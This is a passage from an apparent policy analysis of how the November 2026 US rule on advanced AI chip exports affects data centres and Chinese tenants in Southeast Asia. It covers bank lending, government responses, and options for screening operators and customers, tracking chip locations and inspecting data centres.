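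Anwar's general position is clearer from an interview that The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) summarised on 24 November. He said that Malaysia was leaning towards neither power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, and would keep working with Chinese firms. He also wanted foreign investors to pay if they needed Malaysia's help to protect their supply chains, saying, "We are getting smart as a business."

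Malaysia has behaved much as a hedging state would. It has acted against smuggling and against named companies, asked questions about the wider rule, and reassured China. If anything, it has done more for Washington since the rule than it did in October, whereas the backfire argument would suggest it had become less cooperative.

### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore brought its first charges over suspected server fraud in February 2025, 21 months before the rule. The charges alleged breaches of Singaporean law, not US law.

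Within hours of the rule's announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying it and talking to affected companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that they were also discussing the rule's scope with American officials and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". The ministries stressed that Singapore does not condone companies using its name to get around other countries' export controls.

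Singapore is offering Washington a well-policed business hub and would like easier access to chips in return. It has a strong reason to ask, because under the rule Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand in Singapore without a destination licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

Thai officials were more relaxed in public. The Board of Investment, which approves large foreign projects, said the rule would not affect Thailand because its main digital investors are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the central bank expected a limited impact, subject to conditions.

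The Board of Investment's job is to attract investors, so it has an interest in sounding confident. Its claim is also hard to reconcile with Garcia Herrero's estimate that more than 45% of Thailand's live capacity is linked to China. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a Bangkok think tank, is less optimistic. It believes the rule puts projects worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion) at risk, bangkokbiznews reports. That figure is the value of the projects, not a forecast of losses. The institute sorts the projects into three risk groups by their reliance on the technology and their closeness to Chinese companies.

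In Indonesia, the new cloud company Zankore secured a $3.1 billion loan facility in September. Yam News's *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸* (2026) reports that Citigroup, ING, Natixis and Singapore's UOB want to know whether Zankore can legally obtain its chips. The Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo owns 49% of Zankore, and Nokia and Nvidia back it. The report mentions no Chinese tenant, so the rule may be holding Zankore up merely because of where it wants to install its chips. Critics of the controls worry most about buyers held up for this reason.

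### Beijing's reaction

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November and promised to protect Chinese companies (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June, after BIS confirmed the restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries abroad, the commerce ministry had only urged the United States to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

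In both November statements, China accuses Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries but does not threaten those countries. It has reason to be gentle with Malaysia, because Chinese companies want to stay in their data centres there. It was less gentle a year earlier, when its Commerce Ministry publicly objected to parts of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States.

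Beijing could also apply pressure in private, which would leave little trace in official statements. Malaysia approved about 38 billion ringgit of investment from Chinese companies in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 60 billion from American ones. Delays to a few Chinese factories would get the Malaysian government's attention without any public threat.

China's stronger leverage is over Washington. Garcia Herrero points to China's dominance of critical minerals, especially rare earths, which the two governments will discuss before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

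### Why the banks stopped to ask questions

Banks usually lend against a new data centre's future rent and the equipment inside it. The rule created two risks to these loans within a few days. If the operator can't get its chips, it will have no rent to repay the loan. If a large Chinese tenant has to leave, the operator may have a hall full of expensive chips and too little income.

Some lenders now want to see an American export licence before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Zankore had already arranged its loan but may be unable to spend the money. Doubts at a few banks can also hold up a whole deal, because the bank that arranges a large loan normally sells parts of it to other lenders (syndication). If those lenders hesitate, the first bank has to keep more of the loan than it planned.

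*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about four affected loans worth $7.8 billion in total, which are the first four in this table.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Syndication delayed |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Banks asking more questions |
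| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to underwrite the loan |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent, expected | One private lender withdrew |
| Zankore | $3.1 billion | None named | Banks asking whether it can get its chips |

Bridge accounts for 85% of the $7.8 billion, and only some of its loan relates to the Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance and other clients. Lenders have delayed, questioned or stepped back from these deals, but Faisal knew of none that had been cancelled, so headlines about "frozen" billions are slightly exaggerated. Most of the details come from unnamed people in the industry, including the "people with knowledge of the matter" in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

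Other investors are hesitating too. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026). The Singaporean bank DBS was trying to pass some of the risk on about $1 billion in loans to other investors, but progress has slowed.

Chip shipments may also have stopped. *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (Wong, 2026) cites a Financial Times story, which it describes as a single-source scoop, that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to halt server shipments to buyers in all four countries. The rule requires such a halt for buyers that need a licence and don't have one. Yam News reports that Nvidia has also offered financial guarantees and promised to rent computing power from some customers so that they can finance their chips. This suggests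 that Nvidia does not want to lose these customers.

### Who owns and finances the data centres

Much of the money at risk comes from outside China. Garcia Herrero finds that Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% (about $15 billion) of the region's $48 billion in syndicated data-centre loans since 2023, compared with 19% from European banks and 12% (less than $6 billion) from Chinese banks. These figures cover all data centres, though, and Southeast Asian and Chinese banks both have relatively high exposure to projects with Chinese owners or tenants.

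Garcia Herrero counts only $3.6 billion of loans to projects that earn over 80% of their revenue from Chinese customers. This surely understates lending that depends on Chinese tenants. She acknowledges that the data are scarce, and the delayed Bridge loan alone is almost twice as large, even if only part of it depends on ByteDance. She works for Natixis, one of the banks now questioning Zankore, so her employer has money at stake in this market.

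Specialist landlords and investors own most of the region's data centre buildings. Technology companies built only 16% of the region's capacity for their own use, a third of the share in the United States. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest owners, and their main link to China is ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest, and Garcia Herrero writes that all four are considering selling. The rule may therefore lower the price American investors get for their data centres.

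Bridge, which belongs to the US investment firm Bain Capital, also shows that American ownership offers limited protection. Even if BIS accepts Bain as Bridge's ultimate parent and exempts Bridge from the destination licence, a supplier would still need an end-use licence to send it enough chips for ByteDance. Garcia Herrero assumes that the exemption won't apply to Bridge.

### How much investment could disappear

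Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia's government approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021, according to Teoh. Mustaffa puts the share at 35.2% for the first nine months, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion).

These figures imply that data-centre approvals had slowed before the rule. The government approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre investment in the first half, which leaves 27.7 billion for the third quarter. That is about 21% of all the investment it approved that quarter, assuming the two articles count the same kinds of project. Approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so one quarter doesn't prove much, but the rule would not necessarily be the cause of a weak fourth quarter.

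An approved project may also never get built. Johari said in early November that the country's 117 data centres would need up to 23.5 gigawatts of electricity. Teoh puts current capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, so completing them all would require up to about 17 times as much. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of current capacity serves the Chinese market, which fits Garcia Herrero's estimate of more than 45%.

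The gloomiest forecast comes from an unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because, he said, operators reserved about half of it for Chinese clients. The full half would be lost only if all those clients left and nobody replaced them. He also said that operators book more electricity than they need to lock in the price, since the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. Some of the capacity in his forecast might therefore never have been built, even without the rule.

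By 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, unnamed banking executives had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled and that delays could last up to six months. At least one of the executives was working on the stalled deals. Lenders were already worried about the Megaspeed scandal and the new controls they expected. YTL Power, Megaspeed's landlord in Johor, had by then lost an eighth of its market value in a week.

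Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but has become more selective. Tan has a commercial interest in a healthy market, but his description fits the loans better than talk of a collapse does. On 6 December, Anwar similarly called the situation quite worrying but under control for now, and asked two ministers to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

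### Agreement, dependence or fear?

Governments in the region seem to agree at least partly with Washington on smuggling. A reputation for smuggling is bad for Singapore whatever BIS does, and Singapore was prosecuting people long before the rule. But neither Malaysia nor Singapore had restricted rental before November, and since then they have asked Washington for clarification and access without endorsing the rule's purpose.

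Dependence on American chips explains more of their behaviour on rental. Johari presents compliance as a condition for buying American hardware, not as something Malaysia wants for its own sake. He has little choice, because data centres make up a third of approved investment and Huawei cannot supply many chips.

Fear of penalties probably matters as well, especially fear of the import restrictions that BIS has threatened. Several of Malaysia's firmest steps, including the July 2025 permits and the notice about blacklisted companies, came soon after American action or during intense American scrutiny. But this timing doesn't show whether Malaysia acted out of fear or dependence, because one of the penalties it fears is losing access to the chips. If Washington withdrew its threats, granted licences freely and still got the same help, fear would be a poor explanation.

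The evidence so far suggests that the region's governments have cooperated mainly out of dependence and fear, and partly because they agree with Washington about smuggling. That evidence is thin because the governments have had to do so little. American law applies directly to Nvidia, so the shipments would have needed licences even if Malaysia had said nothing, and banks are pressing data-centre operators on their own initiative.

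A few weeks of cooperation can't show where the region will stand in five years. A government that planned to buy Huawei chips in 2029 would still have good reason to stay on good terms with Washington now, while it has no other supplier. Many of the leases with Chinese tenants have years to run, and the grace period for existing clusters lasts until 17 February. Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for an AI project before the rule and has not yet decided. Its decision will be a better guide than ministers' statements.

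Malaysia could face a harder decision after 17 February. If BIS refuses a licence for a large Chinese tenant in Johor and the operator keeps the chips running, the government will have to decide whether to act against two companies that may not have broken any Malaysian law.

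## Screening operators and their customers as a middle path

Customer screening might prevent a standoff like that. It would allow chip exports to operators that can show whom they serve, and block only the customers or uses that threaten US security. The November 2026 rule already does some of this, because BIS reviews end-use licences case by case and exempts recommender systems. Whether screening works as a middle path depends on what BIS asks operators to prove and whether anyone can check their answers.

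A government can screen by customer or by use. Screening by customer keeps large Chinese tenants out whatever they run, so an operator only has to know who its tenants are and how many chips each one has. Screening by use would let ByteDance keep running video recommendations in Johor but not train advanced models there. The region would lose less business that way, but someone would have to know what the chips are being used for.

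### Approving the operator

In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres. Foreign buyers that BIS has approved in advance under the programme can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires applicants to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it, and to disclose any dealings with blacklisted organisations. Applicants must also describe who can enter the building and log in to the servers, how they monitor activity, and how much computing power each type of use requires.

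The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review applications together. The applicant's government has to give assurances about safe use, so an operator in Johor couldn't get approval without the Malaysian government's help.

BIS can also set conditions, such as its example of a promise not to supply computing power above certain thresholds to countries or entities of concern. BIS therefore had a way to limit rental two years before the November rule, but only for companies that applied. Approval replaces a licence, which operators in Malaysia now need. They didn't need one in 2024, so they had no reason to apply.

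It is less clear what they can apply for. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme in January 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 2026 as the start of its baseline security duties. BIS has since rescinded most of the rule. That may bring back the 2024 terms, but an operator would want BIS to confirm this before spending money on an application.

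Approval would make planning much easier. Without it, an operator that fills a hall in four stages might need four destination licences, and each application could delay the project. Approval could also help the operator answer lenders who ask whether the chips will arrive. The operator would probably still need an end-use licence for a large Chinese tenant, since the 2024 programme covers items that need a licence because of their destination.

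Reviewers can easily check some claims before any chips ship. In its 2025 guidance, BIS tells exporters to be suspicious of a buyer that gives no installation address, or a data centre that can't confirm it has the necessary infrastructure. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, for example, would need roughly 87 megawatts at the ratio Epoch AI uses, so a reviewer could ask for an electricity contract of about that size. The front company in the Supermicro case would have failed this test because it had nowhere to use most of what it ordered.

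Reviewers should also ask who is paying. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that the Aolani project costs about 25 times as much as all the hardware the company had before. This suggests that the customer matters more than the operator, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because a small company can grow quickly after signing one huge customer.

### Finding out who the tenant is

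In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities, much as banks do before opening an account. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify a foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment. They would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

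Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so Commerce could still have completed that part.

The proposal would have done little about most rentals in Johor. It covered American cloud companies and their resellers, so it would have applied to Oracle but probably not to Megaspeed, which is Singaporean. The November rule covers both because it applies to the chips.

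The tests of ownership also differ. The 2024 proposal's test identifies people who own a quarter of the shares. The STOP Shells Act, which the House Select Committee wants Congress to pass, would extend the restrictions on a blacklisted company to its majority-owned subsidiaries. The November rule's licence test is based on headquarters instead of shareholdings, so the same tenant could pass one test and fail another.

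Shell companies are a problem for all of these tests because they hide the real customer. The House Select Committee lists several cases from the chip trade. In Singapore, prosecutors charged people over servers whose stated end user was a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In Florida, the alleged front for shipments through Malaysia and Thailand was an estate agency. Neither sounds like a business that needs AI servers, so a basic check should have raised questions.

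Payment records can reveal more than company registers do. In a Los Angeles case, the money for at least 21 shipments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated end users, according to the committee. Screening that checks the source of payments would have a good chance of detecting this.

Even a careful company with a lot to lose can fail to notice that a customer is buying for someone else. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, produced nearly three million pieces of silicon for the Chinese design firm Sophgo. The silicon ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, although the US had cut Huawei off in 2020. TSMC has faced a potential $1 billion penalty, and the committee cites the case as proof that relying on factories to identify their customers doesn't work.

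The largest tenants in Southeast Asia are easier to identify than smaller ones. Very few companies can put down a $2 billion deposit, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex did according to Megaspeed's records, and a shell company with that much money would raise the question of where it came from. Screening is weaker for a tenant that wants 1,000 or 2,000 chips, which is above the November rule's threshold but a quantity that hundreds of ordinary businesses could afford.

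### Measuring what each tenant uses

Cloud companies normally bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing power each tenant uses. If a tenant has its own racks, the operator can count them. Shared clusters are more complicated. A tenant that uses 2,000 H100s for six hours a day averages only 500, below the limit of 758, but has access to 2,000. The November rule measures access, so the limit presumably applies to the peak.

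BIS could also limit how long a tenant uses its chips, which the threshold does not do. Under a yearly limit of one million chip-hours, a tenant could still run 758 H100s for 55 days, but would need almost three years to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run. Operators could enforce the limit with their billing records, although a chatbot service that runs all year would also reach it.

No operator can see what its tenants rent elsewhere, so a tenant that splits its rentals among unrelated operators looks small to each of them. The 2024 programme partly addresses this by requiring approved data centres to send BIS, twice a year, a list of their customers and a description of how their computing power is used. BIS could add up a customer's rentals across approved data centres, but it would still miss rentals from operators outside the programme.

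Reselling creates a similar gap. A reseller might rent 2,000 chips and divide them among dozens of customers, while the operator sees a single tenant. The November rule counts indirect access, but the operator will learn who the users are only if the reseller tells it. Operators could bar tenants from subletting large numbers of chips without naming the new user, and keep the right to cut that user off.

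AI companies have had trouble with customers who spread their activity across many accounts. The House Select Committee reports that Anthropic found three Chinese developers had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its models. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, which hardly looks suspicious for a busy user. Large training runs can't be divided among accounts so easily, so screening cloud tenants should work better against training than screening accounts works against distillation.

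Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would also help inspectors, who could focus on one hall and check that it has no connection to the others.

### Telling training from other work

An operator can learn quite a lot about what a tenant is running from network equipment and power meters, without looking at the tenant's data. A large training run keeps network traffic and electricity use high day and night for weeks, while the workload of a chatbot or recommender system rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

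The patterns can be misleading, though. In reinforcement learning, a model writes huge numbers of practice answers, which looks much like serving users. A company that processes documents in bulk overnight can look as if it is training a model. Recommender systems also need some training.

Watching for a finished model to be sent out of a data centre is not much use either, because the transfer can be quick. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary for a data centre, can send that in under 40 minutes.

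An operator could limit how many chips a tenant can connect for a single job, which would make training harder without the operator having to recognise it. A limit of a few hundred would barely affect a service that answers shoppers' questions, but would rule out training a frontier model. ByteDance might object that it needs bigger jobs to train the system that recommends TikTok videos. BIS would then need engineers who can judge that claim.

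An operator can't credibly claim not to have noticed a training run the size of Grok 4's. Such a run takes about 133,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 140 megawatts, almost 50% more than the 96 megawatts Megaspeed agreed to lease from YTL. But an operator could plausibly overlook a job that uses 2,000 chips, which is enough to train a useful smaller model or adapt a large one.

Screening by use could probably stop frontier training in an honest operator's data centre, but it probably couldn't stop much smaller jobs. If BIS worries mainly about who has the best model, that may be good enough. But the rule also mentions weapons and cyber-espionage, and a developer might not need a frontier-sized cluster for those.

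### Checking where the chips are

An operator with perfect records of its tenants could still have sent some of its chips to China. The Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch this, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. The options include inspections, statements by the company holding the chips, and signals from the chips themselves, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes.

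Signals work because data can't travel faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it has. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 in each direction:

0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Congestion or interference can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, as long as nobody has stolen its key.

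The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. We have only Foster's account of this conversation, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia has since acted as if tracking is practical. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

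Congress seems close to passing the bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package. Faisal describes the chairman's approval as the last one the bills needed. The package would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

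The version that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises this deadline and points out that periodic inspections alone could satisfy the law. Rehman has no legal background, but the quoted text supports this reading. Commerce could require location signals from every chip or only occasional inspections, which would provide very different levels of security.

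Location checks would have helped trace the Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's count. If the chips had sent regular signals, Nvidia would have known within days which ones had stopped. Some would have been in storage or broken, but inspectors would have had a list of serial numbers to ask about.

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling but not rental, because a location check on a B200 chip in Johor returns the same result whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or Alibaba.

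### Reports, inspections and penalties

Malaysia is considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Anyone planning to build one would have to disclose who will run it, where it will be and how many AI chips they are bringing in, AsiaOne reports. Trade minister Johari wants to make sure chips under US restrictions are for use in Malaysia and not for re-export.

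Under the law as Johari has described it, the government would learn about operators but not necessarily about their tenants. Johari said he could see no law under which to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary if it had bought chips for its own data centres. Renting to Alibaba apparently wouldn't change that. A register of chips alone would not give him a reason to act against a Chinese tenant either.

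The register would still help catch smugglers. BIS will know from licences and suppliers' reports how many chips companies have sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia would know how many chips its operators say they have. If the two governments compared their figures, they would notice any large gap. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) presents the American restrictions as a chance for the region to tighten its oversight.

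Data centres still need to be inspected in person. Rehman argues that these visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator with advance warning can move equipment. Inspectors also need to see the machines running, since dummy servers allegedly fooled auditors in the Supermicro case.

Inspectors can check a sample of servers instead of every chip. Suppose an operator received 5,000 chips in 625 servers, and 31 of the servers, or 5%, are missing. If inspectors choose 63 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and ask to see those servers working, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

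Inspections would not need a huge staff either. The New York Times counted 85 large data centres in the four Southeast Asian countries. If three inspectors spent a week at each one twice a year, the visits would take 510 weeks of work, or about 11 full-time inspectors. The programme would also need engineers to study what tenants run, analysts to trace the tenants' owners, and more inspectors for smaller sites. But staffing would cost little compared with the chips. The 11 inspectors would cost a few million dollars a year, roughly the price of one GB300 rack.

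Staffing still seems to be a weak point. The House Select Committee calls export enforcement under-resourced and wants Congress to give BIS and the Justice Department more people. More money alone wouldn't solve the problem of access, because US officials have no general right to enter a building in Malaysia. The 2024 programme is useful here because operators agree to inspections as a condition of approval.

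Inspecting chips is at least easier in Malaysia than in China. According to a congressional letter that the committee quotes, visits to check on American chipmaking equipment in China require advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted by Chinese security staff. Inspectors could face similar obstacles when checking H200s in Shanghai.

An approved operator that breaks its promises could lose its status and have to apply for licences again. The House Select Committee considers fines too low and blames exporters' poor checks on tight legal caps on civil penalties. But US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $1 billion for a $500 million sale, so the cap isn't so tight for large deals. The bigger problem may be that prosecutors find it hard to prove what a seller knew.

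The committee also wants chief executives to personally certify that applications for high-risk licences are accurate, and to face liability for false ones. This would make it riskier for a company to avoid asking about its customers.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | What they see | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user programme (2024) | Later rewritten; current terms uncertain | BIS and three other departments | Customers, security, chip inventory, uses | Loss of approval |
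| Customer identification for clouds (2024) | Proposal; not final by January 2025 | American clouds and their resellers | Identity, owners, payment, some training | Fines or limits on accounts |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Exporters, operators and BIS | Customers, ownership, computing power supplied | Refused licence, export restrictions, blacklisting |
| Chip Security Act | Close to joining the defence bill | Commerce, with chip companies | Location or inventory of chips | Investigation of missing chips |
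| Malaysia's monitoring law | Under consideration | Malaysian government | Operators, sites, number of chips | Not announced |

None of the five designs covers everything. The 2024 programme comes closest because it combines customer lists, usage reports and inspections, but joining is voluntary for operators.

### Is screening too weak?

Critics who want a ban can cite many screening failures. Server makers failed to catch false end users, Nvidia's own staff inspected an order that Epoch AI counts as smuggled, and TSMC unknowingly made chips for Huawei. The House Select Committee wants to prohibit Chinese entities from having any cloud access to controlled chips, rather than recommending better screening of Chinese tenants.

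Operators also have a financial reason not to look closely at their customers. Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, so an operator that discovers its largest tenant is Chinese may lose most of its income. If the operator chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to look closely, because it could lose the operator's business.

A ban on Chinese tenants would need most of the same checks as screening. The operator would still have to know which tenants are Chinese, and a shell company that got past screening would also get past a ban. The only check a ban removes is on what a tenant is running. This is the hardest thing to verify, but screening by customer avoids it too.

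A better argument for a ban is that computing power is interchangeable. If Alibaba can run its chatbots in Johor, it can use the chips it has at home for training instead. Screening by use would then affect where Alibaba trains its models more than how much it trains them. If the chips freed up at home were H20s or Ascends, they would be worse for training, so the controls would still hold back its training somewhat. But if Alibaba had better chips at home, letting it run chatbots in Malaysia would help it train its models.

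### Is screening too burdensome?

Lawful operators have the opposite complaint, that they have to document their customers, apply for licences and wait because other companies might smuggle chips. This applies even to a Malaysian company that serves only hospitals. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. BIS also didn't show how much diversion it could have stopped by enforcing the old rules better.

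The complaint is fair, particularly for small companies. A cloud company with 50,000 chips can afford a compliance department, while a start-up with 100 may have no one who knows American export rules. Because American companies are exempt, the paperwork also falls mainly on the local companies that Washington says it wants to keep as customers.

Customers may not want to be on a list that goes to a foreign government either. A hospital might accept that its cloud company knows how many chips it rents, but object if BIS knows too. Local privacy or secrecy laws could forbid the disclosure, and the 2024 programme allows for that only in general terms. Chinese tenants also have to worry that a detailed report on their computing power would help their American rivals and the US government.

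Screening could limit how much operators reveal about their customers. An operator could report each tenant's identity and chip count without reporting the data the tenant processes. It could name only tenants above a certain size, such as 100 H100-equivalents, and give a total for the rest. An independent auditor could hold the full list and show US officials only the entries they have reason to ask about.

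BIS could also exempt small orders, as the Diffusion Rule did. But smugglers could then place many small orders, so suppliers would have to report them and BIS would have to add them up.

Screening may burden larger operators less than the current rules do. They already need licences, lenders already want to see those licences, and after Megaspeed many customers will ask questions too. An operator with a standing approval could meet all these demands with one document. But if BIS took a year to review each application, operators would lose that advantage and still have to do the paperwork.

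### Compared with a ban and with open sale

The alternatives differ mainly in who can rent computing capacity and how much checking they require. Open sale here means the policy before the November rule. A ban would bar operators with American chips from serving any Chinese-headquartered firm, however small.

| Policy | Chinese access in the region | Cost to the region | Enforcement effort |
|---|---|---|---|
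| Open sale | Almost unrestricted | Low, apart from its reputation for smuggling | Low for rental; customs checks for smuggling |
| Screening by use | Approved work, plus training that nobody detects | Paperwork; most tenants stay | Highest |
| Screening by customer | Small rentals, plus hidden tenants | Loss of large Chinese tenants | Moderate |
| Ban | Hidden tenants only | Loss of all Chinese tenants | Higher, because every small tenant matters |

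Screening by use takes the most work to enforce, though it sounds the most moderate. Suppose Chinese companies rent 430,000 H100-equivalents in the region and use half for training. Perfect screening would stop training on 215,000 and leave the other 215,000 in use. If inspectors missed a fifth of the training, about 43,000 would still be used for it. That is a third of what training Grok 4 would need, and the capacity would probably be spread over many sites, so it would suit smaller models and experiments better than a frontier training run.

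Screening by customer would remove nearly all of the 430,000 if the rentals are as large as the known deals suggest. The region would have to find other tenants for the data halls or lose the income. In return, operators without large Chinese tenants could get new chips quickly, which would weaken one of the main reasons to consider Huawei.

Screening would also produce information that neither a ban nor open sale provides. Operators would report every six months how many chips each Chinese tenant has and roughly what it does with them, which outsiders can now only estimate. There would be no such reports on a tenant that moved to smuggled chips in Shenzhen.

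Washington could screen most operators by customer, which is practical because it needs little more than names, payments and chip counts, and screen by use only where a cluster is valuable enough to justify constant supervision. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle is the obvious candidate for screening by use. At its forecast size, it would contain about four-fifths of the computing power in the region's four best-known Chinese rental deals, and it has an American operator that BIS can regulate directly. BIS could license that one site on condition that inspectors stay there permanently and Oracle limits the size of the jobs ByteDance can run.
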